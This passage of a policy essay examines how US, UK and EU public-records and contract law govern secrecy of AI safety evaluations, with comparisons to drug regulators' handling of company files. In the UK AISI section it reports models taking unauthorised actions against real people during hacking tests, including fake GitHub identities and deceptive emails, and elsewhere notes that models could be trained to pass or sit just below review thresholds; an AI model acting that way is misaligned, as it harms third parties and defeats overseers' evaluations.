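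CAISI could easily meet the standard for the checkpoint, but it would struggle to meet it for a finding that the model gives dangerous answers. In 1983 the Washington court wrote that competitive harm does not include the effects of embarrassing publicity. Courts have not settled whether that limit also applies to the 2016 rule, but a developer would be unwise to argue only that disclosure would lose it customers.

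Mehta held that events after the agency's decision do not undo its assessment of harm if the agency could not have anticipated them. If CAISI refused to release results in March and the developer unexpectedly published similar ones in May, the journalist might need to make a new request.

### Notice, objection and the company's lawsuit

Under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, agencies must warn companies before releasing their confidential commercial information. The procedure for the checkpoint would be:

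1. The developer marks it as confidential when handing it over.
2. If CAISI thinks it may have to release the checkpoint, it notifies the developer and allows a reasonable time for objections.
3. If CAISI rejects the objections, it explains why in writing and gives a release date.
4. The developer can ask a court to stop the release before that date.

CAISI does not have to notify the developer if it has already decided to withhold the file. The order still refers to "substantial competitive harm", a test the Supreme Court rejected in 2019, but agencies continue to give notice under their own regulations. The order covers records that a company provides, so a developer has no clear right under it to notice about a report that CAISI wrote, and would need to secure that right in its testing agreement.

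The lawsuit in the last step, called a reverse-FOIA suit, exists because of *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, a government contractor, sued to stop officials from releasing reports about its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. It also held that companies cannot sue directly under FOIA or the Trade Secrets Act. But they can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, by arguing that a release would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

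Federal employees who violate the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) face up to a year in prison and a fine. General sentencing law caps the fine at $100,000 for an individual in most cases. A convicted official must also lose their job. Prosecutions are rare, and the statute matters mostly because it supports reverse-FOIA suits. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act covers at least everything in FOIA's Exemption 4, so if FOIA allows an agency to withhold the checkpoint, the Act generally requires it to.

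Companies have a weaker position in these suits than agencies and journalists have in ordinary ones. When a requester sues, the judge decides the question afresh and the agency must justify its refusal. In a company's suit, the judge normally reviews only the agency's file and asks whether the decision was reasonable. A developer should therefore put its best evidence in its letter of objection. It can also join a journalist's case, as the grocers did after the Department of Agriculture lost at trial, chose not to appeal and told them so.

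The Trade Secrets Act and the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule can be read as each depending on the other. The 2016 rule does not apply if another law prohibits disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act prohibits disclosure unless the law authorises it. If FOIA requires release because no harm is foreseeable, then FOIA supplies that authority and the prohibition no longer applies. A developer would argue that the prohibition comes first. Mehta neither accepted nor discussed that argument in the beef case, and he examined harm even for documents he had already called trade secrets. His approach seems better, because putting the prohibition first would make the 2016 rule almost meaningless for business records.

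The Act may also bind an official when FOIA gives the journalist a right to the same information. It covers what federal employees learn through an "examination or investigation" as well as what companies submit. An employee who informally gave a journalist the test scores could face prosecution, even though CAISI might have to release those scores in response to a proper request.

### Secrecy in other federal statutes

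FOIA's Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret. That statute must either leave officials no choice about withholding or set particular criteria for it, and if enacted after October 2009, it must cite Exemption 3. Bank examination reports have their own FOIA exemption, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI tests.

An older law on cooperative research agreements between companies and federal laboratories could fill part of the gap. It forbids agencies to release a partner's confidential information. It also allows a laboratory to withhold results from the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the company. That would solve the hearing-aid problem for CAISI's report if CAISI's arrangement with the developer was such an agreement.

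The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government from public-records requests. The exemption might cover a software weakness that a model found during testing, but a training data mixture seems well outside it. The law was due to lapse on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), but it continues to protect information shared before any lapse.

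### Requests about AI testing so far

Requesters have mostly sought correspondence, minutes and rules. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, Feathers asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, for records of a consortium that advised the institute's AI safety staff. In a March 2025 letter, ADF Media (2025) asked for messages between those staff and consortium members containing words such as "misinformation".

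The most important dispute concerns the White House's framework for reviewing models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is meant to set confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for government access of up to 30 days before a release. In Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), a nonprofit asked four agencies on August 7 for the framework's text, legal authority and list of participating companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. According to El-Mallawany, two other agencies had not acknowledged the request by September 1, when the group sued.

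The lawsuit produced a quick response but little information. By mid-September the group had 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month.

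Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal of October 30. The government withheld 30 records in full, 60 pages in all:

- the seven-page framework, under Exemptions 1 (national security), 3 and 5
- a seven-page draft executive order, under Exemption 5
- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, which name "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before release, under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4

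Both grounds for withholding the framework have weaknesses. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, and El-Mallawany notes that the White House reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only through a special procedure. The Exemption 3 claim relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law, and neither a government policy nor a list of approved partners is plainly information about a cyber threat.

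The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names under Exemption 4, which it says came from developers' confidential customer lists. A customer list reveals who buys a product, so it is more clearly commercial than the names of the execution-drug suppliers. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed.

Even a successful request may come too late to influence a decision about a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025 and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process simple requests. A developer could release and replace a model in that time.

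### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 41 protects information that the department obtained from someone else, if the provider could sue for breach of confidence over its release. It can cover the checkpoint but not the institute's own findings. Section 43 protects trade secrets and anything whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests, whoever produced it, so it can cover a test report that Exemption 4 would not.

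Section 43 allows officials to withhold the report only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, not if the two are equal. Section 41 has no separate balancing test, but officials must consider whether a defence based on the public interest in disclosure would defeat a claim for breach of confidence.

The security exemptions could end many requests before officials reach these questions. Section 23 covers information that the intelligence agencies supplied or that relates to them, and has no public-interest test. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, one of those agencies, so a joint report on a model's hacking abilities would probably be exempt. Section 24 covers other information that officials must withhold to safeguard national security, but they must also weigh the public interest.

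Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 governs requests to the AI Office. It covers documents that the European Commission wrote or received and still holds. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection or investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would harm public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure.

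| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection for a developer's secrets | Exemption 4 | Sections 41 and 43 | Article 4(2) |
| Does it cover the tester's own findings? | Often not | Yes, under section 43 | Yes |
| Can the public interest override it? | No | Yes, directly under section 43 and indirectly under section 41 | Yes, if overriding |
| Must officials consult the company? | Yes, about material it supplied | Official code recommends it | Yes, unless the answer is clear |
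| How the company can challenge release | Reverse-FOIA suit | Breach-of-confidence claim or judicial review | Action in the EU's General Court |

EU judges have let the Commission presume that whole files in merger and cartel cases are confidential, so it can refuse a request without examining each document. They have refused to extend that presumption to clinical reports on medicines. The AI Office will probably seek it for its evaluation files. Its argument is strong while an investigation is open and the test questions must stay secret. After the investigation ends, that argument applies only to questions the office intends to reuse.

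A journalist can also request records from more than one government. Britain's Act has no nationality requirement, and the American and British institutes have tested models together. If CAISI refused to release a joint report, the journalist could ask UK AISI for its copy. Section 27 would let British officials withhold information the United States had given them in confidence, but here too they would have to weigh the public interest. Exemption 4 does not require CAISI to do so.

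## Nondisclosure terms in agreements with safety institutes

CAISI and UK AISI cannot force developers to hand over models. Developers do so voluntarily and can negotiate terms first, usually in a nondisclosure agreement, which limits what the recipient may do with secret information. Officials can accept many of the limits that a company would, but they cannot sign away their legal duties.

### What an agreement can and cannot control

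Suppose the developer in the running example lends CAISI its halfway checkpoint. An agreement could:

- list the people who may use the checkpoint, and exclude anyone with ties to a rival
- limit its use to named safety tests
- ban copies, or require CAISI to delete them by a set date
- let the developer check CAISI's report for secrets before publication
- require CAISI to warn the developer if someone requests the report under FOIA

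The limit on use may be the most valuable of these terms, because other laws do little to restrict new uses. The Trade Secrets Act punishes officials who disclose a company's secrets, but it may not cover an official who puts the checkpoint to a new use within the same agency and tells no outsider.

An agreement cannot override a statute, so if FOIA requires CAISI to release its test scores, it must do so even if it promised not to. The promise would still help the developer in a dispute over the checkpoint, because it would provide the assurance of privacy that the Supreme Court mentioned in the food-stamp case. A judge can also order an agency to produce a confidential report in a lawsuit, though the judge can limit who reads it.

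Congress can ask for the report too, and FOIA's exemptions don't let agencies withhold records from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee an oil company's secret estimates of its gas reserves. The court presumed that the subcommittee would handle them responsibly. But the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so the developer could not sue a member who read out the data mixture on the House floor.

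Nondisclosure terms are also hard to enforce. A developer that sues the United States for breach of contract can generally win only money. To stop a planned release, it would do better to bring a reverse-FOIA suit based on the Trade Secrets Act. It might also have trouble proving that it had a contract. Governments often use the title "memorandum of understanding" for documents they do not mean to be binding, although a court would also consider the wording.

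### The American testing agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and its first agreements with developers were memorandums of this kind. The institute announced these agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

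Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson called the renegotiated agreements "updated MOUs" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

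Neither of NIST's announcements includes the secrecy terms, such as whether CAISI may keep a copy of a model and for how long, or whether a developer can block a report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

According to the May announcement, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A leak of such a version would harm the public as well as the company, because a thief would not have to defeat the safeguards. The announcement also states that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and that a task force of experts from several agencies regularly gives feedback. A clause that limited only CAISI's use of a model might not bind a visiting evaluator's home agency,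 so a careful developer would want every participating agency to accept the same terms. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which protects the model, but the developer's own staff might need security clearances to learn the results.

### The deleted page and the halted reports

Six days after the May announcement, the Commerce Department's page about the new agreements had disappeared. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found an error message in its place and later a redirect to CAISI's site. The department gave no immediate explanation. The page had described tests for cyberattack vulnerabilities, the risk of military misuse and other security flaws, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. NIST's announcement of the same agreements is on its website, so the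 deletion did not conceal their existence or purpose.

A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. The Journal's report, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. It linked the instruction to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within government.

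Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the National Security Agency's (NSA's) role in the new system but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary to justify both the deletion and the block on reports.

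The halt was not total, since Khanna cites a July assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, so the institutes could test it without a confidentiality agreement. The assessment is therefore weak evidence that CAISI can still report on the models American developers lend it.

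Nondisclosure terms normally protect a company from disclosure by the government. In this case, by the Journal's account, the government silenced its own testers, and an agreement that let CAISI publish would not have changed that. A developer that wants outsiders to see a favourable result would have to publish the result itself. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when they described in their own blog posts the security improvements that followed joint tests by CAISI and UK AISI. NIST (2025) then referred readers to those posts.

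### Cooperative research agreements

A 1986 law could give these arrangements stronger protection than a memorandum. It lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs, with companies and other partners. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines a CRADA as an agreement in which the laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources, but not money, to a specified research project. The partner may contribute money as well. A project in which CAISI's staff test a developer's model could fit this definition if the testing counts as research.

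The law's ban on releasing a partner's confidential information has no time limit. The laboratory's director may also protect joint results, normally for up to five years after their development. In 2021, Congress let agencies extend this protection to as long as 30 years for information that might need that long to reach commercial use, and the statute gives nuclear technology as an example. A report on a model's dangerous abilities would be unlikely to qualify, because it isn't being developed for commercial use.

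Suppose CAISI finishes its report on the 100-billion-parameter model in March 2027. Under a CRADA, the director could withhold the protected parts until March 2032, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. The delay would suit the developer, but it could keep customers from learning of a weakness for as long as they used the model. The director could also decline to protect the results, so a developer that wanted the full five years would need the agreement to promise them.

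The law has two drawbacks for developers. Its rule on the partner's information bans disclosure but does not limit how the laboratory uses it. The government also normally receives a free licence to use any invention that the partner's employees make under the agreement, which could include a new safeguard that a developer's engineer devises during joint testing.

It is not known whether the testing agreements use this law. NIST's two announcements do not mention it, although NIST used the term CRADA for CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to test models while keeping them confidential (NIST's *Announcement* (2026)). This suggests that the testing agreements are not CRADAs, but doesn't prove it, because the legal definition depends on what each side contributes and not on the document's title.

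### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order behind the reported halt, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government early access to a "covered frontier model", subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

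This wording covers all three harms that developers fear. Nondisclosure requirements guard against publication, and cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements guard against leaks, including those by people with permission to see the model. The word "use" allows the framework to stop an agency from adapting a model for other purposes after receiving it for a safety review. But the order sets none of these requirements itself, and the word "appropriate" leaves their strictness to the officials who write the framework.

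Officials have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", who may receive it before the public does. The order does not require officials to delete their copies when the period ends, whereas the EU's AI Act requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it.

A developer also could not enforce the order in court. Its last section provides that the order creates no rights against the United States or its officials, so a developer whose model was misused would need a separate signed agreement or a statute to sue under. An executive order also cannot add an exemption to FOIA, because only Congress can do that. Officials can, however, classify information that qualifies for national security protection and then withhold it under FOIA.

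The order calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA uses this process to decide which models are covered. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could lend the government its most valuable model and never see the full results.

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the government has other ways to put pressure on the companies it negotiates with. In June, for example, it used export controls that in effect forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may accept weaker secrecy terms than it would otherwise demand.

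### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on time and briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on August 4. The order required officials to design it with developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that several leading companies had not seen the details before the meeting. The White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies that took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). At the end of October, the government was still withholding it from Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that had sued to obtain it.

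The known details of the framework come from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models. Officials from several agencies conduct the review.

During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the government would restrict the company's access to its own trade secret, presumably to prevent theft or unsupervised use. A developer that relies on an unreleased model for research could lose up to a month of work.

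Officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Under that request, the developer in the example would send the finished model and keep the halfway checkpoint. The order does not mention the data mixture or the architecture file either. The Congressional Research Service warns, however, that participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture and training data, and that a government collection of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

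Many critics object to secret rules more than to secret test results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, said that the country could not regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that they feared customers would favour closed models that seemed to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the arrangement as part of a shift that moves decisions about access to AI out of open politics.

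There is a good case for classifying the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass the tests, or to score just below the threshold for review. A hostile state could learn from the tests which attacks American officials think a model can carry out, and which they have not thought to test.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts much of that case but argues that it does not justify hiding the rest of the system. She compares the system with export controls, where the government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants officials to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limits, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and annual figures on reviews and their outcomes. She would also give developers written reasons for a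 decision and a way to appeal.

The comparison is limited because an engineer knows the length of an encryption key before selling the product, but nobody can measure a model's hacking ability until the model exists. De Mooy therefore proposes publishing a rough screen, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and keeping the detailed tests secret. Developers would then at least know when to expect a review.

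Her argument is even stronger for the secrecy terms. Publishing a rule that officials must delete a model after 30 days, or may use it only for security tests, would give an attacker almost no useful information. It would help a small developer decide whether to take part and let Congress check whether officials follow their own rules. The order classifies the process for measuring hacking abilities but does not require secrecy for the whole framework.

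### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, but more of its findings reach the public than CAISI's. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

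When a company reports an institute's findings in its own document, it decides how to present them and can leave out details that would expose its methods. It could also leave out embarrassing findings. The institute can correct that omission only if its agreement lets it publish separately.

The institute does sometimes publish findings that companies would probably prefer to keep quiet. In August 2026 it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails. Either the institute's agreements allowed it to name the models, or the companies consented. The institute described the models' behaviour without revealing how the companies had built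 them, which suggests that a tester can report a serious problem without giving away a trade secret.

British results can also reach American officials. MeriTalk reports that the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared the results with its American counterpart under a memorandum between the two. A developer that signs only with the British institute should therefore ask for limits on what the institute may share, and for the recipient to accept the same restrictions.

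A nondisclosure agreement matters more directly under Britain's public-records law than under the US FOIA, because the British exemption in section 41 depends on whether the company could sue for breach of confidence. A clear written promise of secrecy makes such a claim easier to prove.

### Private auditors under the White House accord

Six companies have also agreed to let private auditors examine their safety controls. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, made the commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

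1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

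The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

Mascellino's summary of the accord and Stan's list of deadlines include no secrecy terms. Each company will presumably set them in its contract with the auditor. It could require the auditor to work on company premises, as the Illinois law allows, and bar the auditor's staff from working for a rival for a year or two afterwards. The second restriction would matter if one firm audited several of the six companies, since its experts would carry what they learned from one to the next.

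Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's board. Unless an agency obtains the auditor's files, they are not agency records, so FOIA does not apply to them. A court or a congressional committee could still demand them. A private audit is therefore safer than a CAISI test for a developer that worries mostly about publication.

That privacy also makes the audits hard for outsiders to judge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined. She also argues that evaluators need enough evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings. A strict confidentiality clause could deny evaluators both, for example by letting a developer withhold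 the mixture table from an auditor checking a claim about dangerous training data. Such a contract might satisfy the accord, but from January 2028 it would not satisfy Illinois law, which will give auditors of large developers a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work.

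## How medicines regulators keep and release companies' data

Medicines regulators have held drug companies' most valuable files for decades, under rules that specify what stays secret, what becomes public and when. AI developers and testing institutes have had only a few years to work out secrecy terms.

### A drug's file from first trial to approval

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, or IND, which describes the drug, how the company makes it, the results of animal tests and the planned trials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014) forbids the FDA to disclose even that an IND exists, unless someone has already made it public. A developer that wants an inspector to keep a training run's existence secret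 could cite this rule as a precedent. However, an IND's existence often becomes public early, because another law makes companies register most trials beyond the earliest stage in a public database.

The FDA once proposed making companies disclose data from investigational new drug applications (INDs) for gene therapy and for transplants of animal tissue into people. According to BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure*, this would have included their trial plans and their results in animals and people. The agency feared that recipients might pass infections to the public, and thought that only public discussion could address such risks. It proposed the rule in 2001 and withdrew it in 2016, according to FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016). The trials could have harmed people who never agreed to take part, which is also a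 common argument for telling the public about dangerous AI models, but a rule the FDA never adopted is weak support for that argument.

If the trials succeed, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. Until the FDA approves the drug, the agency releases none of the data in the application, even if the application's existence is public knowledge. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) lets the commissioner publish, as an exception, a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a specific issue, for example at an open meeting of the FDA's outside advisers.

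Part of a company's file becomes public when the FDA approves its drug. The company must include a summary of its evidence, in about as much detail as a scientific journal would expect. The FDA or the company may use this summary to prepare a public account of why the agency approved the drug, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA must keep manufacturing methods for biological products such as vaccines secret unless they are already public, or the company has abandoned the product and they no longer count as secret. The rule for ordinary drugs is much the same.

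| Record in the FDA's file | After approval | Closest AI record |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of safety and effectiveness | Public | Summary of safety tests |
| Active ingredients | Public | Names of the main data sources |
| Full formula, with quantities | Secret | Proportions in the data-mixture table |
| Manufacturing method and quality control | Secret | Architecture file, training code and settings |
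| FDA's own tests of a batch of a biological product | Public | A government tester's scores |

The last row supports the journalist's request for CAISI's test report. Under the FDA's rules for biological products, the agency's test records are public and the company's method is secret. A court might divide CAISI's report in roughly the same way. But the FDA releases those records only once the product is licensed, and the journalist wants results for an unreleased model.

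A criminal law, section 331(j) of Title 21, supports these rules. In the version on govinfo, it forbids anyone to reveal a secret "method or process" that the FDA obtained through its main powers, including factory inspections, or to use one for their own advantage. An inspector who used a secret process at a rival company could therefore commit a crime without showing anyone a document, although prosecutors would have to prove the use.

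An AI version of the section would need to close two gaps. The section allows disclosure to any employee of the very large Department of Health and Human Services, so it does little to stop one part of government from passing a secret to another. It also protects only methods and processes, which arguably includes a data mixture as part of a method but leaves out a checkpoint, because a checkpoint is what the method produces.

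### Drug master files

A drug company often depends on a supplier that won't reveal how it makes an ingredient. The FDA still needs to know, because an impurity in the ingredient could harm patients. The solution is a drug master file, which the supplier sends directly to the regulator. It works as follows:

1. The supplier describes its process in a file and submits it to the FDA, which gives the file a number but neither approves nor rejects it.
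2. The supplier writes a letter authorising a particular drug company to refer to the file, and keeps the FDA supplied with a list of everyone it has authorised.
3. The drug company puts a copy of the letter in its own application, in place of a description of the process.
4. An FDA reviewer reads the application and the master file together.
5. If the reviewer finds a fault in the process, the FDA sends the details to the supplier. It tells the drug company only that the file has a problem.
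6. If the supplier later wants to change the process, it must warn each authorised company beforehand so that the company can update its application.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), an authorised drug company gains no special right to read the file. It may see only what the ordinary public-disclosure rules allow anyone to see.

An AI regulator could use the same arrangement for a data vendor. Suppose a vendor removes papers on dangerous viruses from a large collection of scientific text and sells the rest to the developer in the running example. The vendor doesn't want the developer to learn its filtering rule, because the developer could then do the filtering itself. The vendor could file the rule with the regulator and authorise the developer to refer to it. The regulator could then check the developer's claim that the model was not trained on those papers, without showing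 the developer the rule.

The arrangement would suit a cloud provider even better. A company that rents chips to several developers could file one description of its guards, network design and access controls. The regulator would review it once and rely on it for each customer, and no developer would learn how the provider protects the others.

This arrangement would protect a data vendor less than it protects a chemical supplier. The developer has to receive the text to train on it, so it can study the text and guess what the vendor removed. The developer would also be responsible for a model whose training data it could not fully check. Drug companies accept a similar responsibility partly because they can test an ingredient for impurities when it arrives. A developer could search the text for known virus papers, but it would struggle to find every passage that gives away the same information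 in other words.

Drug suppliers also have a strong reason to cooperate, since their customers can't sell a drug without approval. In most places an AI developer needs no approval before releasing a model, so its vendors would have less to gain from filing a master file. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the three American state laws on frontier models provide for such files. A central collection of suppliers' secrets would also attract thieves, and hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency's systems in 2020.

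### Public Citizen v. FDA

The narrow definition of a trade secret that courts in Washington use under FOIA comes from a dispute over FDA files. The Public Citizen Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked the agency for safety data from trials of artificial lenses implanted in the eye. The trial judge used a broad definition, under which almost any information that gives a business an advantage could be a trade secret.

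In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that definition because it had developed in lawsuits between businesses, for example over disloyal employees, and had nothing to do with what citizens may learn from their government. The definition would also have made FOIA's separate protection of confidential commercial information largely redundant. The court instead required a trade secret to be directly linked to the process of making the product. The results of the lens trials were not trade secrets because they had no such link, though the FDA could still try to withhold them as commercial information. The FDA later copied the court's definition into its regulations.

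Under this definition, the results of an AI safety test could not be a trade secret. That has mattered less for FOIA requests since the 2019 food-stamp decision made other commercial information easier to withhold.

The narrower *Public Citizen* definition could still matter under laws that protect only trade secrets, such as the redaction clauses in California, New York and Illinois. A court that applied it to those clauses would not let a developer redact test results as trade secrets, however valuable they were to a rival. Courts are more likely to use the broader definitions in general trade-secret law, because the clauses do not deal with public-records requests. A legislature that wants test results to be public should therefore write the narrower definition into the statute.

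### Clinical reports in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews most new medicines for the European Union, publishes the clinical reports that companies submit. It adopted this policy in 2014 and put the first reports online in 2016. The reports set out how a company ran each trial and what it found, and can be thousands of pages long. The agency publishes them after a medicine is approved or refused. The company proposes and justifies redactions, and the agency decides whether to accept them. It suspended most publication in 2018 because of its move from London after Brexit, and resumed in 2023.

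People can also request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, and two companies went to court to stop the agency from granting such requests. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a clinical report on Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick tablet for dogs. Both wanted the courts to presume that each entire report was confidential. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, supported them.

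The Court ruled against both companies in January 2020. An EU body may presume that a class of documents is confidential, but it can choose to examine each document instead. A company that objects must identify the passages it wants to protect and explain how their release would harm it. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.

A developer that marked every page of a safety evaluation "confidential" would have a weak case under these rulings. It would do better to identify the page that lists its data proportions and explain what a rival could do with them. This approach is harder to apply to a checkpoint, because officials cannot black out the valuable parts of a set of weights and release the rest.

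### Data exclusivity

Drug companies can tolerate publication of their trial results partly because data exclusivity limits how rivals may use them. Until a set period has passed, a regulator may not rely on the original company's trials to approve a competitor's copy of a drug. The period is eight years in the European Union and generally five years for a new chemical drug in the United States. For biological products, the FDA may not approve a copy for 12 years.

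If the EMA publishes a clinical report in 2027, a rival can read it and learn from it the same day. But until the exclusivity period ends, the rival can't ask a European regulator to treat the report as proof that its own copy works, so it would have to run its own trials. Exclusivity restricts who may rely on information, even after it is published. Monsanto's dispute with the Environmental Protection Agency was partly about the same distinction between knowing information and relying on it. RAPS's *Brand-name drugmakers, generic drugmakers at odds over Voquenza exclusivity* describes a current dispute about how the FDA applies exclusivity to new chemical drugs and drugs for infectious diseases.

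Data exclusivity would do little for a frontier developer. It works for drugs because a company needs a regulator's approval to sell them, and the regulator can refuse an application that relies on another company's evidence. A rival that learned a developer's data mixture would not need anyone's approval to train on it. Exclusivity would become useful if a law required safety evidence before a model's release. A company that adapted someone else's open model might then want to rely on the original developer's tests, and legislators would have to decide whether the company should pay for them.

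### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA can't approve a drug in its current form, it explains why in a complete response letter. For years the agency usually kept these letters secret, and companies chose what to tell investors and patients. In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing them, but industry objected and the agency did not act. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusing approval, of which the press releases mentioned 93, or about 14 percent.

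That figure is a reason for caution about relying on AI developers to report a government tester's findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A press release can reasonably omit trivial reasons, such as a minor fault in a label, but omitting six reasons in seven goes well beyond that, even though the figure counts trivial reasons equally with serious ones.

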